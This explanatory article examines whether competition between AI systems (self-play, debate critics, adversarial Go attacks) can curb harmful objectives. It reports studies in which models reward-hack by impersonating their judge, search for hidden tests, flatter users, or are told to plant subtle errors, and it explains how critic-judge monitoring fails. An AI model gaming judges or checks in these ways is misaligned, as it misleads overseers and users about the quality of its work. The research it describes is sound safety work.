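# Can competition between AI systems steer them away from harmful objectives?

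## What it would mean for rivalry to redirect an AI system

Researchers have proposed competition between AI systems as one of several ways to keep them from harmful ends. It is meant to address misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. A system's work becomes harder for people to check as the system grows more capable, and a rival AI might do some of the checking. Developers can train a model against an opponent that is rewarded for exposing its errors, or pit an attacking model against a defending one. After release, AI advisers might compete for one user's trust or for customers in a market, and some writers hope that powerful AI systems will police one another.

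The idea comes from both game-playing AI and politics. Programs became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against themselves. In politics, the doctrine of checks and balances divides power among offices so that each has a motive to resist the others, and the author David Brin has proposed the same arrangement for AI. Rivalry works differently in the two cases, because a chess program's opponent changes what the program learns, while checks and balances leave officials' ambition in place and change what they can achieve by pursuing it.

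### Rewards, judges and reward hacking

Most of the training contests use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards the actions that earned more. A program that scores a point each time it reaches the cheese in a maze will, after enough mazes, head for the cheese. A simple rule can award the points in a maze, but essays and medical advice need a judge, meaning whatever scores the contest and so supplies the reward. The judge may be a person who picks the better of two answers, a reward model (a network that has learned to predict such picks), a second language model, or a rule such as a suite of software tests. When a language model's verdict is the reward, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

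Judges make mistakes, and training tends to produce reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward by exploiting those mistakes instead of doing the intended task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a crude example. A Gemini model was trained on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. With no rival to contradict it, the model learned to write commentary into its solutions that impersonated the judge. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

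Rules can be abused in the same way. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, some by searching the project's history for the later fix and others by searching the file system for hidden tests. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in earlier training environments where the answer did leak. If that is right, a behaviour can outlast the conditions that rewarded it, so changing the conditions may not be enough to change the behaviour.

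### Zero-sum and general-sum games

In self-play, a model trains against itself or copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. AlphaZero learned chess this way. Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A constant-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to a fixed number, is strategically the same. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for and against an answer before a judge. The answerer might receive 0.75 and its critic the remaining 0.25, so each can gain only at the other's expense.

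Most economic interactions are general-sum, meaning the players can gain or lose together. Suppose two sellers earn 2 each if both keep their prices high and 1 each if both cut them, while a seller who cuts alone earns 3 and leaves the other with nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to cut, because this is the only set of strategies from which neither seller can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The customer then gets low prices, though neither seller was aiming for that. But both sellers would prefer high prices, and if they interact often enough, they may find a way to maintain them. Collusion is this kind of coordination between supposed rivals at the expense of the party their rivalry was meant to serve.

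Two players in a zero-sum game have no reason to collude, because no outcome leaves both better off. This is a large part of the appeal of zero-sum training. But it holds only for the payoffs the designers wrote down. If both systems' objectives also include some outcome beyond the score, the game between them may be general-sum.

Zero-sum games also have stronger mathematical guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, where both sides see the whole position. In poker, where cards are hidden, or in general-sum games, it can cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that settles on rock teaches its copy to play paper, which leads to scissors and then back to rock, and the resulting policy may be easy to beat. Even a stable equilibrium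 does not guarantee good behaviour, because the definition concerns only the players' own gains.

### Three claims that look alike

The claim that rivalry keeps AI systems out of trouble can mean that it changes their aims, makes bad behaviour unprofitable, or blocks the effects of that behaviour. People often confuse these meanings. The difference matters most when the rival leaves, falls behind or starts to collude. A changed aim may then persist, but the other two protections end.

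The boldest claim is that rivalry changes what a system aims at. An aim here is whatever end the system's behaviour keeps serving when circumstances change, so the evidence has to come from changed circumstances. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows why. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform video game in which the only reward was a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and still made its way competently to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had called for the same behaviour throughout training, so nobody could have told them apart by watching the agent there.

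Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. A rival could conceivably have a similar effect, but only if the contest puts the system in situations where a good aim and a bad one lead to different actions, and the good aim wins.

An AI system's earlier aims can still influence its behaviour after it is trained on new ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied 108 small maze-running agents. They trained 96 of the agents in two stages, first to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then to reach another. They tested all 108 in 276 environments that offered a choice between two objects. The features that an agent had learned to seek in the first stage still influenced its choices after the second, even when those features were not part of the second goal.

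These are toy mazes, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports something similar in a language model. Earlier training had made a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 misaligned. After 10,000 corrective training examples, it gave no misaligned answers on the standard evaluation, but it still showed substantial misalignment when its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) was about coding.

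A model's good behaviour in front of its rival is weak evidence about its aims. Better evidence would be good behaviour when the rival is absent, in settings unlike the contest, and especially in settings that resemble the one where the bad aim formed.

A more modest claim is that rivalry changes which behaviour best serves the system's aim, without changing the aim itself. A shopkeeper who cares only about profit will weigh goods honestly if a competitor would expose a false scale. An experimenter can test this claim by keeping the system the same and varying the rival. If the claim is right, behaviour should improve when a competent rival is introduced and worsen again when it is removed. That relapse would refute the idea that the system's aim had changed. The system also needs some way to respond to rivalry, through further training or by anticipating exposure, since Gui's coding models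 kept up a habit that no longer benefited them.

One experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears on both claims. They instructed a model to give wrong answers, then trained it on the judge's verdicts as usual. The model stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a model that had never received it. The recovery itself cannot be attributed to rivalry, because it happened without a critic as well as with one. It is also limited evidence that the model's aim was reformed, since an instruction in a prompt is a weak form of aim. The researchers left misalignment acquired in training to future work.

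Finally, rivalry might leave a system's behaviour unchanged but let another system block the harm, as a spam filter stops messages without changing what the sender does. To test for this, researchers can count the harms that get through with and without the blocker, and the good actions it stops by mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind. A model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The experiment involved no training, so the critic could only help the judge catch wrong answers, not make the proposer more honest.

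### When a rival makes honesty pay

The claim about payoffs is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a user asks a model about a false belief they hold, and the model can either correct the belief or flatter the user by agreeing. If the judge approves honest answers 60% of the time and flattering wrong ones 70% of the time, a model trained on approval gets an average reward of 0.6 for honesty and 0.7 for flattery, so training favours the wrong answers.

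Real judges sometimes have this bias. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to affirm what a user believes, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured how often publicly available reward models show this bias. For each question that contained a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, the winning answer became more sycophantic on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less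 sycophantic on the rest.

People's preference for agreement is weaker than the example might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in one collection and slightly negative in another. The 60/70 judge is therefore plausible for some questions but a poor model of judges in general.

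Now add a rival that exposes a wrong answer with probability q and discredits an honest one with probability f. Assume that an answer earns nothing once the rival has exposed or discredited it, and that the judge otherwise behaves as before. Flattery earns 0.7(1 − q) and honesty earns 0.6(1 − f), so honesty pays if

0.7(1 − q) < 0.6(1 − f), or equivalently q > 1/7 + 6f/7.

A rival that never discredits an honest answer has to expose only one wrong answer in seven. If it discredits 10% of honest answers, the share of wrong answers it exposes (q) must exceed about 0.23. If it discredits 50%, q must exceed about 0.57.

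For honesty to win, q must exceed a threshold that is always higher than f (unless f is 1, when honesty earns nothing and cannot win). A rival whose attacks succeed equally often against right and wrong answers lowers both payoffs in the same proportion, so flattery keeps its lead. The rival helps only if its attacks succeed more often against wrong answers. Rivalry alone does not guarantee this, because a critic rewarded whenever an answer fails gains from discrediting honest work just as it does from exposing error. A rival can also create an incentive to flatter. If the judge already approved honest answers 70% of the time and wrong ones 60%, a rival with q at 0 and f above 1/7 would make flattery more rewarding than honesty.

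How far the model's behaviour then moves depends on how strongly training optimises for reward. Shapira and colleagues analyse the standard set-up, in which training maximises reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. The ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. If flattery and honesty start out equally likely, β is 10 and the reward is the average approval rate, flattery rises to 73% of answers without a rival. With a rival at q = 0.3 and f = 0.1, flattery earns 0.49 against 0.54 for honesty, so training reduces it to 38%. If β is 50, flattery rises to 99% without the rival and falls to 8% with it.

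This arithmetic does not depend on the model's aim. A model that seeks approval and a model that seeks the truth would both answer honestly once q is high enough, so an observer could not tell them apart by their answers. The example also shows that a rival can change a model's incentives while blocking few wrong answers. With q at 0.15 and f at 0, honesty is rewarded only slightly more than dishonesty, but enough training would in principle make the model almost entirely honest. If the model could not adapt, the same rival would be a poor filter, since the judge would still approve 59.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 70% without the rival.

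In practice, q seems to rise above f when the critic is skilled and the judge checks its objections. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models. In three of them, adding a critic cut the rate at which the judge endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, compared with a judge given only the proposer's defence, while wrongful rejections stayed roughly flat. In the other two, the critic brought no measurable benefit. It was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without verifying them. The researchers caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

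## What agents learn from self-play in games

An agent learns little from an opponent that is too weak, and self-play always supplies one of equal skill. Researchers have used self-play longest in games. Games also make it easier to study because the rules determine who won, so an agent can't win by flattering a judge.

### How the loop works

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, learns through self-play. KataGo follows AlphaZero's design. Given a board position, a neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore likely continuations, and it tends to find better moves than the network's first choice. The program plays whole games against itself, using this search to choose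 moves for both sides. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search results and its estimates of winning are closer to how the games ended. The adjusted network is used to play the next games, so the search starts from better estimates.

Self-play gives an agent lessons of rising difficulty that nobody has to write. A beginner that plays a master loses whatever it does, so it learns little from the results about which of its moves were good. The result of a game carries one bit of information if both sides are equally likely to win, but only 0.08 bits if one side wins 99 games in 100. An agent that plays a copy of itself stays near even odds, where results are most informative. When it discovers a new trick, its opponent has the trick too, so the agent then benefits from learning to counter it.

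### Cycles, averages and guarantees

An agent that learns to beat its latest copy does not always make progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that responds only to its latest opponent cycles forever. If it responds to the whole record of past throws instead, its individual throws still cycle, but their proportions approach one third each, which is the Nash equilibrium. For example, a learner that opens with rock then throws paper twice, because paper beats the rock in the record and ties with the paper. Paper and scissors then do equally well against the record. If the learner breaks ties by switching, it goes on to throw scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times and so on. After nine throws it has played four rocks, two papers and three scissors, and after 300 it has played 100 rocks, 101 papers and 99 scissors.

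In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent cannot profit from a player who picks each throw at random with equal probability, because any throw the opponent makes will win, lose and tie equally often. If the player instead throws rock half the time and the others a quarter each, an opponent can exploit this by always playing paper, which wins half the throws and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per throw.

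In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent, even one that knows the strategy in advance. Idealised forms of self-play converge to such a strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, however, the average of all the learner's past play converged, so a developer who keeps only the latest version may not get this guarantee.

In general-sum games, even a perfect equilibrium offers no such protection. Suppose two drivers each score 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they do not. Keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria, and self-play may settle on either. An agent that learned to keep left scores 1 with its copy but 0 with people who keep right. More self-play will not correct this, because the agent's training score is already at its maximum.

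### Hide-and-seek and the physics of the arena

The best-known demonstration of a self-made curriculum comes from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, so the hiders had time to prepare. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they received no points for doing so.

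At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to drag boxes together, lock them and shelter behind them. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to move a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move.

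The researchers expected the contest to end at this point. But by 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to the locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding it to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because an agent could move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it moved the box too. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

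Nobody had intended agents to surf on boxes, and the agents also exploited other flaws. Baker and colleagues report that hiders ran out of the arena behind a screen of boxes and that agents took advantage of inaccuracies in the physics simulation. The designers had added a 10-point penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

The hiders' response to box surfing is a small example of one AI system policing another. Surfing lost them points, so they learned to stop it by locking the boxes, which improved their score. They had no incentive to restore the physics that the designers had in mind. If a loophole had not hurt either team's score, neither team would have learned to stop it.

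In the reported self-play experiments, all the agents shared the parameters of a single network, so the same network learned to hide when it was on one team and to seek when it was on the other. Competition made it better at both without favouring either aim. The designers wrote the reward rule that determined which aim it pursued.

The skills were also narrower than they appear in the videos. The researchers gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same simulated world and compared them with agents starting from scratch and agents trained purely to explore. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and reached higher final scores on three of the five tasks. On building a shelter around a cylinder, which looks most like what they had practised, they reached the same score as agents starting from scratch but took slightly longer. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were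 too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily.

### The blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. KataGo lost even though Go should suit self-play better than almost any other task, because it is a two-player zero-sum game in which both sides see the whole board.

Researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new program, the adversary, only on games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the goal was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During its search, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

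The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained a second adversary against this version, which gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

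The adversary using the ring attack won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, so a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors can occur even at a superhuman level of play. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

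In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program against ring attacks by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which one was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network examined 4,096 positions per move.

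In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two defences of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training a defender for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old architecture caused the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

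| Defended program | Attack | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Further retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
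| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker new to the defender | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The ring attack also beat the transformer, which played at a professional level, so the old architecture did not cause the weakness.

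With a modest amount of search, the nine-round defender usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But a new attacker defeated it by slightly changing the shape of the ring, although people find the variants about equally easy to handle. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

These defences made attacks harder, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make them impractical. As of 2024, however, none of the three defences had withstood a newly trained opponent. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in self-play itself, because a player whose only opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may never reach positions that both misjudge. If so, playing against a copy is a poor way to expose the errors a learner cannot detect on its own. Wang and colleagues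 suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which may be more robust but requires more computation.

### Diplomacy and the conventions of other players

KataGo had a weakness even though the theory of zero-sum games supports self-play in Go. The theory offers less support in Diplomacy, where seven players move simultaneously and compete for majority control of 34 supply centres on a map. Two neighbours who support each other can both gain at the expense of a third, so each player has to judge whom to work with. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk and can negotiate only through their moves.

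*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy by self-play without human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, which removes the need for allies. In the full game, a single DORA did no better than average against agents trained on human games, while a single one of those agents lost by a wide margin against DORAs.

This is the driving example on a larger scale. DORA had learned a way of playing that worked well among its copies but differed radically from how people play. Each kind of agent did worse when it was outnumbered by the other. This suggests that the game has many equilibria and that self-play found one that people do not use, so the results do not show that DORA was simply a weak player. Having more than two players does not always cause this problem. The researchers note that self-play from scratch had succeeded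 in six-player poker, where alliances matter less.

Later work reintroduced human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that searches for an equilibrium but penalises the agent for departing from a model of human play. The resulting agents predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and played substantially better.

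The penalty works like the one in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of approval training, where the starting probability of each option is multiplied by e^(βr). Suppose the human model stays loyal to an ally 90% of the time and attacks 10% of the time, and attacking is worth 1 point more. With fixed payoffs, the agent attacks 23% of the time when β is 1 and 94% of the time when β is 5. The human data supply a convention that self-play could not have found, and the designers decide how strongly it influences the agent by choosing β.

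### Language models that play themselves

Developers have since used self-play to make language models more capable outside the game. Debate and the training of attackers against defenders can both use self-play, but two projects from 2025 used tasks with no safety content and had a program determine the score.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides and received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Because winning may be easier from one side than the other, the method subtracts each side's average result. If the first player averages 0.3, a win for that player counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning, and their written working shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

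The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not used in training. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, and training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%. Models that had already had more training improved much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model trained on reasoning gained 1.4.

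Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared reasoning patterns. They used GPT-4.1 to label the models' written reasoning and found that working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of late games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values, which is natural in poker, appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

Training against an improving opponent seems to have helped reasoning more than training against a fixed one. A model that trained against a fixed Gemini model went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5% of them, but its reasoning gains were smaller than the self-play model's and levelled off once it had found strategies that Gemini could not counter. The self-play model won 51–52% of games against its own recent versions throughout training, as expected when the opponent is steadily improving too.

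Some of the improvement may come from something more basic than better reasoning. The untrained model won 0.2% of its games against another Gemini model at Pig Dice, which it had not practised. After training on tic-tac-toe alone, it won 97.6%, the same score as an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Such a large jump in a dice game suggests the untrained model had trouble playing properly at all. Part of what the model learned from self-play may be what instruction training teaches.

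*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to play two roles, proposer and solver. The proposer writes a small programming puzzle, such as a program and an input whose output the solver must predict. A computer runs the code to check that the puzzle is valid and to establish the answer. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, but earns nothing if the solver always or never gets the puzzle right. This rewards the proposer most for puzzles that are as hard as possible but still solvable. If the solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, the proposer earns 0.875, and if it succeeds in four out of eight, the proposer earns 0.5.

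A 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks without human-written training problems. Its combined average was 1.8 points above the previous best among comparable models, some of which had trained on tens of thousands of curated problems.

Most of this gain came from practice on puzzles with reliable answers, and only a modest part came from the contest between the roles. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but only prompted the proposer, a related general-purpose model reached an overall score of 45.4%, compared with 46.8% under the full method and 39.8% before any training.

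The same model also behaved differently in the two roles. The proposer often made its programs needlessly convoluted, while the solver, when asked to reconstruct a program, tended to write a more efficient one. Each habit suits the reward for its role. A model that reasons better because of such training can use that ability for good or bad ends, and neither set of benchmarks measures which it pursues.

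Zhao and colleagues reported one output that worried them. At training step 132, a version of their model based on Llama-3.1-8B was planning a puzzle and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended further work on safety.

The statement is weak evidence of a hostile aim. The proposer had been told to write a puzzle that demanded deep reasoning and would be given to a "test subject" as an IQ test, with difficulty among the criteria. Outsmarting the reader is a fair, if grandiose, description of that task. The researchers say that this model occasionally produced concerning reasoning, but they show one example and give no rate. Testing whether self-play caused such statements would require counting them before and after training, and again with a proposer rewarded for something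 other than difficulty.

### Whether bluffing carries over

If habits of calculation transfer from poker to mathematics, habits of deception might transfer too. Poker rewards bluffing, and so does Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority lies about its identity while the others try to find it. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which describes a model trained to play Werewolf, argues that bluffing in the game is fundamentally different from deceiving people in the real world, and that developers should make sure the ability stays confined to games. The distinction is ethically sound because the players have agreed to be lied to, but whether a trained network deceives only within games is an empirical question.

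The SPIRAL results only hint at whether self-play makes models more willing to deceive users, because they measure skill in games. The model trained on all three games won 84.0% of the time against a Gemini model at Truth and Deception, a game it had not practised, up from 49.6% before training. Most of that rise does not require practice in bluffing, since the model trained only on tic-tac-toe, in which there is nothing to conceal, won 79.9%. When the three single-game specialists played Truth and Deception against one another, the poker specialist did worst, with 45.4%.

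Researchers could directly test whether learning to bluff in a game makes a model more deceptive elsewhere. They could train one copy of a model on a game that rewards bluffing and another on an equally demanding game with no hidden information, then compare how often each misleads people in ordinary tasks. Finding no difference would be reassuring but incomplete evidence, because misbehaviour can persist in particular settings, as it did in the corrected GPT-4.1 model. A model that learned to bluff at cards might be honest in general conversation but bluff in a salary negotiation, so the test should include settings with stakes, opponents and private information.

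## Training a model against a rival critic

Outside games, a fallible judge usually has to score a model's work, and the model may learn to fool it. Debate training adds a critic that gets more reward when the judge rejects the model's answer. If the critic learns to expose the model's tricks as fast as the model finds them, correct answers may remain the easiest way for the model to win.

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reported that training debaters through self-play helped a judge reach better verdicts on reading-comprehension questions. Those debaters had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues instead let the generator choose its own answer and measured whether a critic made those answers more accurate. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether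 a rival can steer training away from reward hacking.

### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the model it supervised. The researchers wanted to imitate a future in which developers use each generation of AI to help train the next. They chose mathematics because known answers let them measure accuracy, although debate training never used those answers.

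A round of debate has five steps:

1. The generator reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. Its limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times independently.
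4. The generator receives r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. A critique that exceeds the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring responses in each role more likely. Both roles share one set of weights, so each update changes the generator and the critic together.

For each problem, the program picks one role at random, keeps everything before that role's turn fixed, and samples several responses to learn which are better. Suppose the generator has made a sign error. One critique identifies the error and turns six of the eight votes against the solution, so it scores 0.75. Another criticises the wording and turns only one vote, so it scores 0.125. Training then favours critiques like the first. But a false critique that turns six votes against a correct solution also scores 0.75.

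Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, they trained the generator on the judge's votes without a critic. To estimate an upper limit on performance, they replaced the judge with a program that rewarded the generator only when its final answer matched the known correct answer.

### How the critic kept the judge reliable

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower 95% bound | Runs |
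|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (baseline) | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Known answers (ceiling) | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

The critic added 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7, closing about 45% of the gap. That percentage is less certain than the gain, because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the same gain would close about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

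The larger benefit was that the judge stayed reliable. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than guessing. Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. The coefficient is

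(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose a generator produces 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Three imaginary judges might treat them as follows:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Generator's average reward | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the generator | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
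| Fooled by the critic | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

A developer who could see only the reward would think that the generator fooling its judge was the best of the three.

This is roughly what happened in the baseline, where reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the correlation held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

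This stability matters more than two points of peak accuracy because developers would use debate on questions where they have no correct answers to check against. They could not tell when accuracy had peaked, and because the reward would still be rising, they might keep training after accuracy had started to fall.

In one late baseline example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile as her boss adds to it. She has typed letter 8 of 9 before lunch, and the problem is to count the typing orders possible afterwards. The generator answered 128 by treating letter 9 as always the next one typed. The correct count is 704, which includes cases where she had already typed letter 9 or where it arrived later in the afternoon. The judge accepted the solution, which repeated its conclusion many times and included remarks approving of the logic, written as if by the critic and the judge.

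In a debate run, the generator made a comparable mistake by assuming that a quantity could reach the edge of its range. The critic pointed out, in under 100 words, that an equation in the solution has only one real root at that value, while the problem requires three positive ones. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the generator.

Part of the stability may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. Kenton and colleagues do not report a baseline run slowed to match, which would be a fairer comparison. The higher peak is harder to explain by slower training.

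The researchers also checked whether the two roles were still learning. Since a steady win rate in self-play can hide progress on both sides, they matched generators and critics from slightly different points in training. The generator improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved for roughly the first quarter. The researchers saw no clear rock-paper-scissors cycles, but they only matched versions about 5% of training apart. As with KataGo, a new opponent trained against the finished generator might find errors that the original critic missed.

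A second experiment used a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and had to give its verdict in fewer than 50 words. When the generator trained without a critic, it quickly learned to fool this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting the generator reply to the critique slowed it further. With both, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge with a critic. The reply didn't help the normal judge, which had remained reliable without it.

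### Models told to give wrong answers

The model in these results initially had no particular tendency to deceive. To make the generator give wrong answers, Kenton and colleagues told it to solve each problem correctly in private, plant a subtle mistake that changed the final answer, and present the result as a sincere solution. They trained this generator with and without a normally instructed critic, first under the standard judge and then under the weakened one. In a further run with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

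At first the generator followed the instruction, often clumsily. It jumped to answers that its own working did not support, and sometimes it stated in the visible solution that it was supposed to be wrong. As training continued, it stopped following the instruction, with or without a critic. Its peak accuracies under the standard judge were similar to those of the normally instructed runs, which reached 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one.

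Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than disguising a wrong answer. The critic again led to a higher peak and a more reliable judge. Its effect is clearest from the run with a weakened judge and no critic. In that run, the generator spent about the first 20% of training learning to disregard the researchers' instruction to deceive, and then learned to fool the judge in a way they hadn't asked for.

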